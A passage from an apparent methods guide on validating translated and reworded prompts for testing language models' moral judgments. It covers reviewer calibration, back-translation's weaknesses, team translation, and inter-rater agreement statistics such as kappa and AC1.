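These figures come from a version of XSTS that merged scores 4 and 5. A later study with all five scores confirmed the general findings, but the published figures don't show how well reviewers agree on the difference between a 4 and a 5. That difference can be crucial for a moral prompt. "Call now" is more insistent than "call", and the definition of a 4 allows a change in "potential implication". A translation that turned "looked at" into the Spanish for "snooped in" could arguably earn a 4.

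Requiring an XSTS score of 5 would catch "snooped" but also reject harmless changes in formality. It makes more sense to use XSTS as a rough first screen and ask separately about severity, blame and the other dimensions on the checklist.

Whether a score of 3 is acceptable depends on the prompt. The instructions give "2 LBs of rice" and "1 KG. of rice" as an example of a 3. Two pounds is about 0.9 kilograms, which is close enough for a story about shopping but not for an arithmetic question.

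A high average doesn't rule out such errors. If 95% of translations score 5 and the other 5% score 2, the average is still 4.85.

### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

Different people review each language, so a low average score may reflect strict reviewers rather than poor translations. To tell these apart, Licht and colleagues had every group of reviewers also rate the same 1,000 calibration pairs. Each pair contained a machine translation and a human translation of the same text, both in English. Earlier reviewers had agreed on the scores, with 200 pairs at each level from 1 to 5, so each group's average should be 3.0.

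Suppose a small calibration set has five pairs, and one reviewer of Spanish and one of German rate them as follows:

| Calibration pair | Agreed score | Spanish reviewer | German reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The Spanish reviewer's scores are 0.2 too high on average, and the German reviewer's are 0.4 too low. If the real translations average 4.5 in Spanish and 4.1 in German, the corrected averages are 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3 for Spanish and 4.1 + 0.4 = 4.5 for German, which puts German above Spanish.

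The corrections in the actual study were about this large. Before calibration, translations from Hindi into English averaged 4.94 and those from Bulgarian averaged 3.70. Afterward, the averages were 4.64 and 4.19, so the gap shrank from 1.24 points to 0.45. Calibration also raised the correlation between human ratings and an automatic measure of translation quality from 0.80 to 0.85. The higher correlation is only modest support for the method, because the automatic measure has well-known faults.

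Simple addition can push a score off the scale. A translation system with an average of 4.8 and a correction of 0.3 would end up at 5.1. Licht and colleagues propose shrinking large corrections and those near the ends of the scale. For an upward correction α to an average x, the new average is

x + tanh(5 − x) × tanh(α)

The function tanh is close to its input for small numbers and never exceeds 1. With x = 4.8 and α = 0.3, the result is about 4.86. They also found that corrections above 0.5 tend to overshoot, because reviewers who rate the calibration set very oddly may not rate real translations the same way. The calibration task is somewhat different because reviewers compare two English sentences.

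Calibration helps compare languages, but it can't identify defective pairs. In the example above, the Spanish reviewer's generosity came entirely from pair B, which had an important difference in meaning. Subtracting 0.2 from all the Spanish scores corrects the average but doesn't show which other translations the reviewer scored too high. A researcher choosing prompts for an invariance test should look at reviewers' individual mistakes on the calibration pairs, especially those near the pass mark.

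### Marking errors

Reviewers can mark each error in a translation and rate its severity, instead of giving the whole translation one score. The best-known system is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which the translation industry uses to check professional work. Reviewers sort errors into categories such as omission, wrong register (for example, too informal) and capitalization, and a formula turns the counts into a score. According to Licht and colleagues, reviewers can usually detect such fine-grained errors only in fairly good translations.

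The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main annual comparison of translation systems, used a simpler method called error span annotation for most languages in 2025. The reviewer highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100.

Highlighting serves the same purpose as copying out words on the rating form. The severity labels need care because a translation reviewer might call "snooped" a minor error of word choice, while someone testing moral verdicts should probably call it major.

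Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *PISA-Bench*, marked errors in a set of 122 school test questions that GPT-4 had translated from English. One native speaker per language checked 50 random questions for missing content and distorted meaning. GPT-4 also looked for errors in the translations, using a prompt based on MQM:

| Language | Error-free, native speaker | Major errors, native speaker | Minor errors, native speaker | Error-free, GPT-4 |
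|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88% | 0 | 3 | 72% |
| Chinese | 86% | 0 | 6 | 66% |
| German | 86% | 2 | 4 | 65% |
| Italian | 82% | 0 | 9 | 75% |
| Spanish | 76% | 3 | 8 | 77% |

The native speakers found no critical errors, while GPT-4 reported between 10 and 21 per language. Haller and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was too critical. That may be true, but each language had only one reviewer, who could have missed errors. A second reviewer for each language would have helped settle the question.

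The two checks also rank the translations differently. Spanish has the lowest share of error-free questions according to the native speaker and the highest according to GPT-4. The Spanish reviewer may have been the strictest of the five, which a shared calibration set could have shown.

The native speakers' figures don't quite match. If 88% of 50 French questions were free of errors, six contained at least one error, but the table lists only three. Some of the percentages or counts must be wrong, or the reviewers counted errors in different ways.

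In the native speakers' check, "critical" meant that a sentence contained more than one major error. A translation that dropped the word "not" but was otherwise perfect would therefore have no critical errors, even though it asked the opposite question. So finding zero critical errors doesn't show that the translations kept their meaning. For an invariance test, it would be better to call an error critical if it could change the right answer.

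Reviewers need to see the whole prompt, including any images. The school questions included images, and Haller and colleagues left the text in them in English. Even a perfectly translated question about a graph can be harder than the original if the reader has to match a Spanish word in the question to an English label on the graph.

### Back-translation

Back-translation became a standard check in cross-cultural psychology after Richard Brislin's paper "Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research" (1970). One bilingual person translates the English text, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. If the two English versions differ in meaning, the researcher looks for the cause, corrects the translation and repeats the process. The method is attractive because it lets researchers help check a translation into a language they don't know.

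Besides this comparison, Brislin proposed checking whether people respond to the original and the translation in the same way, for example by asking readers questions about a passage or having bilinguals answer a questionnaire in both languages.

The weakness of the method is that the researcher judges the translation without reading it. Here is what could happen to different parts of the nurse example in Spanish:

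| English | Spanish | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "without asking" | *sin permiso* | "without permission" | Real error, caught |
| "a nurse" | *una enfermera* | "a nurse" | Hidden change: the Spanish nurse is a woman |
| "medical record" | *récord médico* | "medical record" | Hidden error: the phrase is odd in much of the Spanish-speaking world |
| "medical record" | *historia clínica* | "clinical history" | False alarm: this is a normal Spanish term |

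The third row shows how a back-translator can hide an error by repairing it. In Spain, *récord* usually means a sporting record. A back-translator who knows English will recognize a clumsy copy of "medical record" and write that. The back-translation then matches the original English exactly, but a reader in Spain may have to guess what the nurse was looking at. Skilled back-translators may be particularly likely to do this because they are good at working out what a muddled sentence was supposed to mean.

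A back-translator can also introduce an error that the translation doesn't contain. If the Spanish correctly says that the nurse looked at the record but the back-translator writes "examined", the researcher may change a translation that was already right.

Such problems appear to be common. In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr studied the records of back-translations made for the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the original questions, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers also checked the translations themselves. Judged against their findings, back-translation had caught some problems, missed many others, and raised quite a few false alarms.

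For an invariance test, hidden problems are worse than false alarms, because a false alarm wastes some time or, at most, a usable prompt, while a hidden problem may be mistaken for a fault of the model in the results.

Licht and colleagues also tried back-translation. Professionals translated machine translations back into English, and reviewers compared the results with an English reference. Reviewers had great difficulty telling human translations from machine ones this way, although reviewers who compared the source and translation directly could do it reasonably well. Back-translation may not have caused the difficulty, because reviewers had the same trouble comparing two English texts without any back-translation. Still, these results give little reason to use back-translation when bilingual reviewers are available.

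Controlled comparisons of whole questionnaires also give back-translation little support. In 2010, Peter Hagell and colleagues compared two Swedish versions of a questionnaire for people with rheumatoid arthritis. One team had used back-translation. For the other version, a bilingual panel wrote a translation and a panel of ordinary Swedish speakers revised it. Patients preferred the panels' wording, while bilingual judges had no clear preference. The two versions measured quality of life about equally well.

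Epstein and colleagues (2015) compared four French versions of a health education questionnaire, made with or without back-translation and with or without an expert committee. Bilingual judges preferred the versions that a committee had worked on, and back-translation added little. Patients' answers had similar statistical properties in all four versions.

The similar statistics are less reassuring for an invariance test, because one bad translation can matter far more there than one bad item does in a long questionnaire. Hagell and colleagues' result also suggests that bilingual reviewers are not typical readers. They can easily follow a phrase that sounds foreign because they know the language it came from.

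### Automated round trips

Software can do the whole procedure. One program translates the prompt, the same program or another translates it back, and a classifier estimates whether the two English versions have the same meaning. This takes seconds, so researchers can check thousands of prompts, but it has the same weaknesses as back-translation by people, plus some new ones.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, found a way to detect some translation errors without knowing the target language. They took short English statements, reversed each one by adding or removing "not", and translated both versions separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong. For example, one program gave the same Swahili sentence for "refrigerator does not cause ham_to_cook" and "refrigerator does cause ham_to_cook".

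They did this for 710 pairs of opposite statements in each of five languages, using three translation programs. In Swahili, the programs gave both statements the same translation in 63, 113 and 67 pairs, respectively. In Spanish, no program did so for more than five pairs.

They then tested whether automatic checks would catch these errors. For the program with 113 identical Swahili translations, the round-trip check accepted the translation as a match for both opposite statements in only three cases. A check based on embeddings, which compared the English and Swahili directly, did so in 78. The round trip was clearly better here, but it may have made more than three errors, because in some of the other 110 cases it may have accepted the translation for the wrong statement and rejected it for the right one.

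It did worse in another test. Wang and Hu took 39 correct human translations per language and inserted "not" into the English, so that the two should no longer match. The round-trip check accepted this many of the altered pairs:

| Language | Accepted, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 |
| Swahili | 13 |
| Hindi | 14 |
| Hausa | 20 |
| Yoruba | 30 |

Some of the edits were faulty. For instance, changing "doing nothing" to "not doing nothing" makes a double negative that isn't a simple reversal. These faults affect the exact counts, but they can't explain why the same English edits got through so much more often in Yoruba than in Spanish.

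A likely reason is the pass mark. The check scores each translation from 0 to 1, based on the classifier's confidence that each English version follows from the other. Wang and Hu set the pass mark for each language so that at least 90 of 100 good human translations would pass. The mark was 0.16 for Spanish, but they had to lower it to 0.0017 for Yoruba because back-translation badly damaged even good translations. With a mark that low, the check accepts almost any score and so will accept many errors.

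One of the translation programs often gave the same repetitive Yoruba output for different statements, and in 309 pairs of opposite statements, both statements got the same translation. The round-trip check accepted the shared translation for both statements in all 309 pairs. Anyone who reads Yoruba could presumably have rejected that output immediately.

An author also compared the English originals of 60 texts with their back-translations. An earlier version of the check had accepted 30 of these texts and rejected the other 30. Eight of the accepted texts seemed to have changed in meaning, and four of the rejected ones looked like reasonable paraphrases. Nobody judged the translations themselves, so translating back into English may have introduced some of the apparent changes.

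Wang and Hu tested specialized, fairly small translation programs, not general-purpose language models. Language models might lose fewer negations, but they might also be better at guessing the intended meaning of a faulty translation, which would make hidden repairs more likely. Researchers can at least run the test with opposite statements on their own translator before relying on it.

### Translating as a team

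Survey researchers have developed an alternative to back-translation called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Janet Harkness and colleagues developed it, and the European Social Survey uses it. For the nurse prompt, it could work like this:

1. **Translation.** Two translators independently write Spanish versions. One writes *sin preguntar*, which is literally "without asking", and the other writes *sin permiso*.
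2. **Review.** The translators meet a reviewer who knows both languages and understands the test. They compare the versions and notice that *sin permiso* settles whether the nurse was allowed to look.
3. **Adjudication.** Someone with the authority to decide chooses the final wording, perhaps after asking the researcher whether the nurse's permission should remain open.
4. **Pretesting.** A few Spanish speakers who haven't seen the English read the prompt and explain in their own words what happened and what the question is.
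5. **Documentation.** The team records the options, the decision and the reasons.

Reviewers compare the two translations in Spanish, so they don't have to infer what the Spanish says from an English back-translation. Comparing independent translations also reveals ambiguities in the original. If competent translators disagree about "without asking", English readers may disagree about it too.

One risk of the team method is that people who have agreed on a wording may miss its faults. The main obstacle to using the method in tests of language models is the number of prompts, since five people can reasonably discuss 50 but not 12,000. If many of the prompts come from a few templates, the team can translate the templates carefully and leave bilingual reviewers to check the words that fill the gaps. Otherwise, a researcher could use the team method for a small core set and report the results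 on that set separately.

### Checks in multilingual moral studies

Studies of moral judgment across languages usually rely on lighter checks. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, used language models to translate 847 dilemmas from English into Chinese and 1,048 from Chinese into English. Two native Chinese speakers fluent in English independently reviewed a random sample from both directions and confirmed that "semantic content and moral framing were preserved".

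The translators' instructions asked for natural, colloquial language, with cultural adaptation where appropriate. The paper prints a few of the results, with the Chinese put back into very literal English:

| English | Chinese, literally |
|---|---|
| "YouTube clips" | videos on Little Red Book, a Chinese app |
| "frenemy" | "plastic sister" |
| a sister-in-law who "lives at home" with her mother | at around sixty, she still "lies flat" in her mother's home |
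| "4 yrs ago I bought a house" | bought a house four years ago "before marriage" |

The first two changes seem sensible. "Plastic sister" is slang for a false friend, and a literal translation of "frenemy" might puzzle Chinese readers. The others are more worrying. "Lying flat" is slang for opting out of effort and ambition, so it makes the sister-in-law sound lazier. Who has a claim to a house can depend on when somebody bought it. The complete posts may contain the woman's age and the timing of the marriage, in which case the translator only moved them. But a reviewer should have to list changes like these.

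Li and colleagues also measured the similarity of the English and Chinese embeddings. They rightly point out that a low score, such as the 0.43 for "frenemy" and "plastic sister", doesn't prove that a translation is bad. The sentence about the house got 0.77, the highest of the paper's examples, so high scores are no more conclusive.

In a further check, five language models rated which moral values, such as loyalty or fairness, mattered to the person who wrote each dilemma. The ratings of the English and Chinese versions correlated at 0.89 for dilemmas originally in English and 0.83 for those originally in Chinese, and the average ratings barely shifted. This is evidence against a systematic bias in the translations, but individual dilemmas could still have changed in meaning. The researchers also repeated part of the study with Google Translate, a good precaution because two translation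 systems are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, a study of moral reasoning in six languages, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used translation and back-translation to produce versions of an English dictionary in the other languages. The dictionary scores words for their association with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and they used it to measure which values a model's explanation drew on.

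Single words are hard to check by back-translation because no context shows which sense the translator chose. An automatic translator might turn "right", in the moral sense, into the Spanish *derecha*, which means the right-hand side and has nothing to do with morality. *Derecha* translates back to "right", so back-translation would miss the error. Even a correctly translated word may need a different score, because the scores were derived from English and a word for "honor" or "duty" might carry more moral force in one language than in another.

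Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, draw more cautious conclusions from their check. They used Google Translate to put 12,000 short dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, and checked a small sample by back-translation and with native speakers. They call the results "controlled linguistic variants, not culturally localized dilemmas", and say their study doesn't test whether people in different cultures would interpret the dilemmas the same way.

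### Same words, same meaning, same moral weight

Multilingual tests of moral judgment need to distinguish between three ways that two texts can match. The texts can correspond word for word, have the same meaning, or describe something that people in two cultures regard as equally serious. A match of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. "Plastic sister" isn't a word-for-word translation of "frenemy" but means roughly the same thing. *Récord médico* closely follows the words of the English "medical record" but may not convey its meaning.

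In one of Agarwal and Choudhury's dilemmas, a teenager discovers that a younger sibling has been lying about doing homework and must decide whether to tell their parents. A translator can express this exactly in Hindi or Arabic, but people may disagree, between cultures and within them, about how much children owe their parents, how much siblings owe each other, and how serious it is to neglect schoolwork. Even in a flawless translation, the dilemma's moral weight might therefore differ between groups of readers, making the choice harder for one group than for another.

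Bilingual reviewers can judge whether two texts have the same meaning, but they are less able to judge whether the act described carries the same moral weight in both cultures. One person's sense of how serious an act is in two cultures is weak evidence about either. It is better to ask people in each place, in their own language, how serious the act is and compare their answers.

A model can also infer something about a prompt's setting from the prompt's language. Li and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a couple staying with relatives shower together, and the hosts ask them to stop. A model's answer was that the hosts were at fault when the story and the model's reasoning were in English, but that they were right when both were in Chinese, on the grounds that shared bathing can cause awkwardness "in Chinese family culture". The story doesn't state that the family is Chinese. The model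 may have inferred this from the language, or from the instruction to reason as "a native Chinese speaker".

That inference may be reasonable, since most people who write about their families in Chinese are Chinese. It also means that even a perfect translation may lack information equivalence with the original. The simplest remedy is to state the setting in both versions, for example that the family lives in Ohio. If the verdict still changes, a difference in the assumed setting is a less likely explanation.

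Replacing YouTube with Little Red Book moves the story to China. That suits a study of how a model advises Chinese users about a familiar situation, but not a test of whether the model gives the same answer about the same events. Translators need to know the study's aim before they start, and reviewers need to know it to judge whether the change is an error.

Researchers who want to know whether a model respects local moral views can avoid translation altogether. Farid and colleagues say they don't treat language as a direct proxy for culture, and they include a set of dilemmas that speakers of each language wrote and judged. Models matched the local majority's judgment best in English (an average score of 0.75 out of 1) and worst in Hindi (0.32). Translation errors can't explain that gap. But the dilemmas differ between languages, so the Hindi ones may have been harder, and the comparison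 is not an invariance test.

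## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers usually report how often raters agreed, whether the raters compared two English prompts or a prompt and its translation. Low agreement may mean that the instructions are unclear, that some raters are careless, or that people can reasonably read the prompts in more than one way. High agreement is reassuring, but it can be misleading when nearly all the pairs are good, as they often are after screening.

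### The main measures

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs, each made up of a source prompt and a variant:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater accepts** | 188 | 5 |
| **First rater rejects** | 5 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 190 of the 200 pairs, so their percent agreement is 95%. However, each rater rejected only seven pairs (3.5%). If each had rejected seven pairs at random, they would still have agreed on about 93% of the pairs, because both would have accepted nearly everything.

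Chance-corrected measures try to allow for this. Most have the form

(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected under some model of chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the model predicts, and a negative result means less. In the table below, *r* is the share of all ratings that are rejections, while *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares for each rater separately.

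| Measure | Suitable design | Expected agreement for accept/reject ratings | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two raters judge the same pairs | No correction | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters judge every pair | *r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) | 0.26 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every pair gets the same number of ratings, usually three or more | *r*² + (1 − *r*)² | 0.26 |
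| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps allowed; categories or scales | Almost the same as Fleiss' kappa | 0.26 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Any number of raters, with gaps allowed; categories | 2*r*(1 − *r*) | 0.95 |

With more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa compares them two at a time. If *a* raters accept a variant and *b* reject it, out of *n* raters in all, the observed agreement is

[*a*(*a* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

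For example, if two of three raters accept an item, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so the agreement for that item is 1/3. The observed agreement for the whole study is the average across all items.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, a common choice is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha also suits a study that divides 1,000 pairs among ten raters, with two ratings for some pairs and three for others.

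*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, treats alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) explains more exactly that, when no ratings are missing, alpha uses the rejection rate of all raters combined, as Fleiss' kappa does, plus a small correction for the number of ratings. In the example, alpha is 0.262 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.260.

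These measures describe how well individual raters agree. The average of several raters' scores is more reliable than a single rater's scores. By a standard formula, if the reliability of a single rater's scores is 0.5, the reliability of the average of three such raters is 0.75. A study should therefore state which figure it reports.

### Why kappa falls when nearly all pairs are good

In the example, the expected agreement is 0.9325, which is 0.0675 below perfect agreement. The raters' actual agreement of 0.95 is 0.0175 above the expected level, so kappa is 0.0175/0.0675, or about 0.26. Suppose instead that the pairs had been much worse, so that both raters accepted 95, both rejected 95 and they disagreed on ten. Agreement would still be 95%, but expected agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.90.

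It is tempting to dismiss the low kappa as a quirk of the formula, since the raters disagreed on ten pairs in both cases. But in the original example, those ten disagreements involve most of the rejections. The specific agreement on rejections shows this directly:

(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 5 + 5) = 4/14, or about 29%

When one rater rejected a pair, the other also rejected it 29% of the time. When one accepted a pair, the other also accepted it 97% of the time. If the raters had rejected half the pairs, with the same overall agreement, both figures would be 95%.

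The 29% matters most for an invariance test because the check is meant to find defective pairs. The two raters rejected 12 different pairs between them, but they both rejected only two of them. Each rater may have missed defects that the other noticed, or most of the ten lone rejections may have been false alarms. We can't tell which from the percentage, so somebody has to read the 12 pairs.

With so few rejections, kappa is also very imprecise. If the second rater had agreed with one more of the first rater's rejections, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.38. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.58 for the observed value. James recommends always reporting such intervals. Adding planted items with known defects makes the estimate steadier, but kappa then measures agreement on the planted defects as well as the natural ones.

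Kappa can be low even when bad pairs are common. The annotators of AUGMENT's synonym swaps had kappas of only 0.16 and 0.23, although 23% to 38% of those paraphrases were invalid.

### The dispute over kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The example shows one of them: raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if most items belong to one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses the two paradoxes to compare several measures of agreement.

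The other paradox is that kappa can rise when raters reject items at different rates. If the first rater had made all ten of the lone rejections, agreement would still be 95%, but Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.27, because a strict rater and a lenient one should agree less often by chance. Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.26, since it combines the raters' rejection rates. The effect is small here but can be much larger when raters disagree more.

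Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately, like the 97% and 29% above.

Kilem Gwet blamed the paradoxes on kappa's model of chance and proposed AC1 in 2001. Gwet reasoned that raters can agree by chance only when they guess, and that raters who put nearly everything in one category are probably not guessing much. In the example, the agreement expected by chance is therefore only about 7% under AC1, compared with 93% under kappa. In simulations that Menzner and Leidner cite, AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

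Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, even suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. Agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as an example of the paradox.

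The evaluators' counts suggest that the low kappa reflected real disagreement about which trials were community trials. One evaluator found four, another found six and the third found none. The 84% agreement corresponds to 48 trials, which all three must have labelled as individual trials because the third evaluator found no community trials. At least one evaluator called each of the other nine a community trial, but two evaluators agreed on that label for only one of them.

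Vach and Gerke objected in 2023 that AC1 is not a corrected version of kappa. In Menzner and Leidner's summary of the objection, replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model, so the two numbers measure different things. If raters reject pairs independently and at random, kappa will be about zero on average, but AC1 can be far above zero. For two raters who each reject a random 3.5% of pairs, AC1 would be about 0.93, only slightly below the 0.95 in the example.

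AC1 can stay high even if the raters never agree that a pair is defective. Suppose both raters accept 190 of the 200 pairs, and each rejects five that the other accepts. Kappa falls to −0.03, but AC1 is still 0.95. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, is also about 0.95 both here and in the original example. They consider it a strength that such measures stay close to the percent agreement, but it is a weakness when the goal is to find rare defects.

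This happened in the audit of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 100 altered dilemmas. One reviewer reported unintended changes in 19 dilemmas and the other in eight, with only one dilemma in common. These counts give an AC1 of about 0.67, a Cohen's kappa of about −0.04, and a specific agreement on the changes of 2/27, or 7%. The reviewers agreed on where the problems were about as often as if they had marked dilemmas at random.

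Verbal labels can add to the confusion. A popular scale by Landis and Koch calls kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the labels are inappropriate for AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa's. It would be a mistake to call the audit's 0.67 "substantial".

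Still, agreement that nothing is wrong can be valuable. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who inspect an aircraft and leave nearly every box on a list of defects unticked. Their agreement is informative if they really considered each defect. By contrast, two people who argue over whether a picture shows a duck or a rabbit will agree that it doesn't show a horse, a cow or a pig. Asking them about more animals raises their overall agreement without making them better at telling ducks from rabbits. Likewise, raters who answer six questions about each prompt may have high average agreement because four of the six hardly ever apply, so agreement on each question is more useful than the average.

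Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, reporting percent agreement alongside it, and checking whether a different coefficient would change the conclusion. For two raters, printing the four counts is even better, since readers can then calculate any measure they like. If there is room for only one more number, specific agreement on rejections is probably the best choice for an invariance test.

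### Agreement is not equivalence

Raters can agree perfectly that two prompts have different meanings, so a reader needs the ratings as well as the agreement coefficient to know whether the raters found the prompts equivalent.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report both. They tested whether language models that grade other models' answers give different grades when the grading instructions are reworded. For each kind of grading, they compared the original instructions with four rewordings by Claude 3 Opus. Three annotators rated whether each pair of instructions required the same task. The average rating was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81.

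The high coefficients mean that the annotators gave similar ratings, not that they rated every pair as fully equivalent. On a five-point scale, the score of 76 out of 100 would correspond to an average of about 4, which leaves room for noticeable differences. A high kappa or alpha also requires ratings that differ between pairs, so the annotators must have largely agreed that some pairs were less equivalent than others. A researcher should look at those pairs first.

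For example, one version reads "Is the response understandable?", while another has graders judge whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but accurate explanation could be understandable without being easy, so a careful grader could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Subasic and colleagues note that the longer wording may raise the standard slightly.

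The models graded very consistently when given the same instructions repeatedly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. When the instructions were reworded, agreement fell, though the paper gives the average kappa as 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another. Differences in meaning probably don't explain the whole drop, because ten people who graded 650 items with the same reworded instructions reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. Alpha for that study was only 0.63, however, so the size of the gap between people and models depends partly on which coefficient is used.

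Agreement also doesn't show that raters applied the right standard. James distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently people rate, from validity, which is whether they rate what the researcher meant to measure. Raters whose guidelines let "snooped in" pass for "looked at" may agree perfectly. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments. Experts with the same background may also agree because they share a blind spot.

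### Agreement with an automatic screen

Some studies report how often people agreed with software, which readers can easily mistake for agreement between people. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured a question's "accessibility", the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. They produced and screened the paraphrases much as in *Same Question, Different Answers*, except that the models judging the paraphrases did not include the one that wrote them.

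Five annotators then divided 1,072 pairs among themselves and judged whether the two questions in each pair asked "the exact same thing". Their judgments matched the screen's decisions for 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the dataset:

| Questions | Pairs | Agreement with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 232 | 98.0% |
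| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 380 | 97.7% |

Faghih and colleagues state that this is not agreement between annotators. They report one judgment per pair, so nobody can calculate how often two annotators would have agreed.

The annotators were checking paraphrases that the screen had kept, so the percentages are the share of those paraphrases that people accepted. An annotator who said yes to everything would have matched the screen perfectly. Kappa wouldn't help, because it would be zero if the screen accepted every pair in the sample, even if people had accepted 98% of them. It would have been more informative to have a second person judge a few hundred of the same pairs, mixed with some paraphrases that the screen had rejected.

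Still, the figures are good evidence that gross errors were rare. The few that remain matter most for strict measures. Faghih and colleagues call a question "reliable" for a model if the model answers every tested wording correctly, so a single defective paraphrase could make a reliable question look unreliable. If 2.5% of paraphrases were defective and the defects were spread at random, about 16% of questions with seven paraphrases would have at least one defect.

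### When disagreement is a sign of ambiguity

Careful raters sometimes disagree because a text supports more than one reading. Researchers often treat this disagreement as error and remove it by voting or averaging.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting human disagreement. One of the competition's datasets contains 500 pairs of questions from Quora. The same four annotators scored every pair from −5 to 5 for how far the questions were paraphrases, and briefly explained each score. They gave the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4.

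The average of 1.25 suggests lukewarm approval, but none of the four annotators expressed that view. The low scorers may have reasoned that a spaceship and its pilot are different things. The high scorers may have read both questions as asking whether someone has encountered aliens. Both views make sense, and the right one for an invariance test depends on what the test is about.

The competition also gives some evidence that annotators differ in consistent ways. The best system predicted individual annotators' scores with an average error of 0.8 points on the 10-point range, compared with 3.6 for always guessing the most common score. The leading systems used the written explanations, which may give away the score, so the result probably overstates how predictable people are. One team noticed that the third annotator, who gave the alien questions a 5, leaned toward positive scores. Part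 of the disagreement about a pair may therefore come from a rater's general leniency rather than the text.

In the largest study of such disagreement, *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had four trained annotators rate 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences in the USTS dataset on the 0-to-5 similarity scale. For 6,051 pairs (40.5%), the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, was above 0.5. The researchers had looked for difficult pairs, so ordinary paraphrases should cause less disagreement.

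They illustrate what an average hides with three sets of five ratings, all of which average 3:

- 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- 1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5
- 2, 4, 2, 4, 3

Everyone agrees in the first set, one person dissents in the second, and opinion is divided in the third.

Adding raters can show how much people disagree without necessarily reducing the disagreement. Wang and colleagues added 15 raters to samples of 100 contentious and 100 uncontroversial pairs. Four raters were enough to describe opinion on the uncontroversial pairs. On the contentious pairs, the average and spread of the ratings kept shifting until about 15 raters had been included, and substantial disagreement remained.

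The researchers then had 15 more people rate all 6,051 contentious pairs. The average spread in this second group was 0.42, compared with 0.76 among the original four raters. Some decrease was to be expected because the researchers had picked pairs on which the original raters disagreed, and part of that disagreement was due to chance. Across both groups combined, the average spread was 0.56, about twice the 0.27 for uncontroversial pairs. Some of the ambiguity was therefore real, but less than the original four ratings suggested.

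Even when raters disagree widely, they usually don't split into two opposing camps. In a test set of 2,000 contentious pairs, only about 11% had a substantial second cluster of scores, and most of the others had scores spread around a single center. A pair like the alien questions, with two high and two low scores, might look less divided if 15 more people rated it.

Disagreement also varies with language. Native English speakers' ratings of translated pairs were more spread out than Chinese speakers' ratings of the originals, even though professional translators had checked the translations. So good agreement on English prompts is weak evidence that raters would agree on Spanish prompts.

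### Discarding, rewriting or keeping a disputed pair

The right way to handle a disputed pair depends on why the raters disagreed, so it helps to have their reasons and the words they copied out. A researcher should also set the rules for handling disputed pairs before seeing the model's answers.

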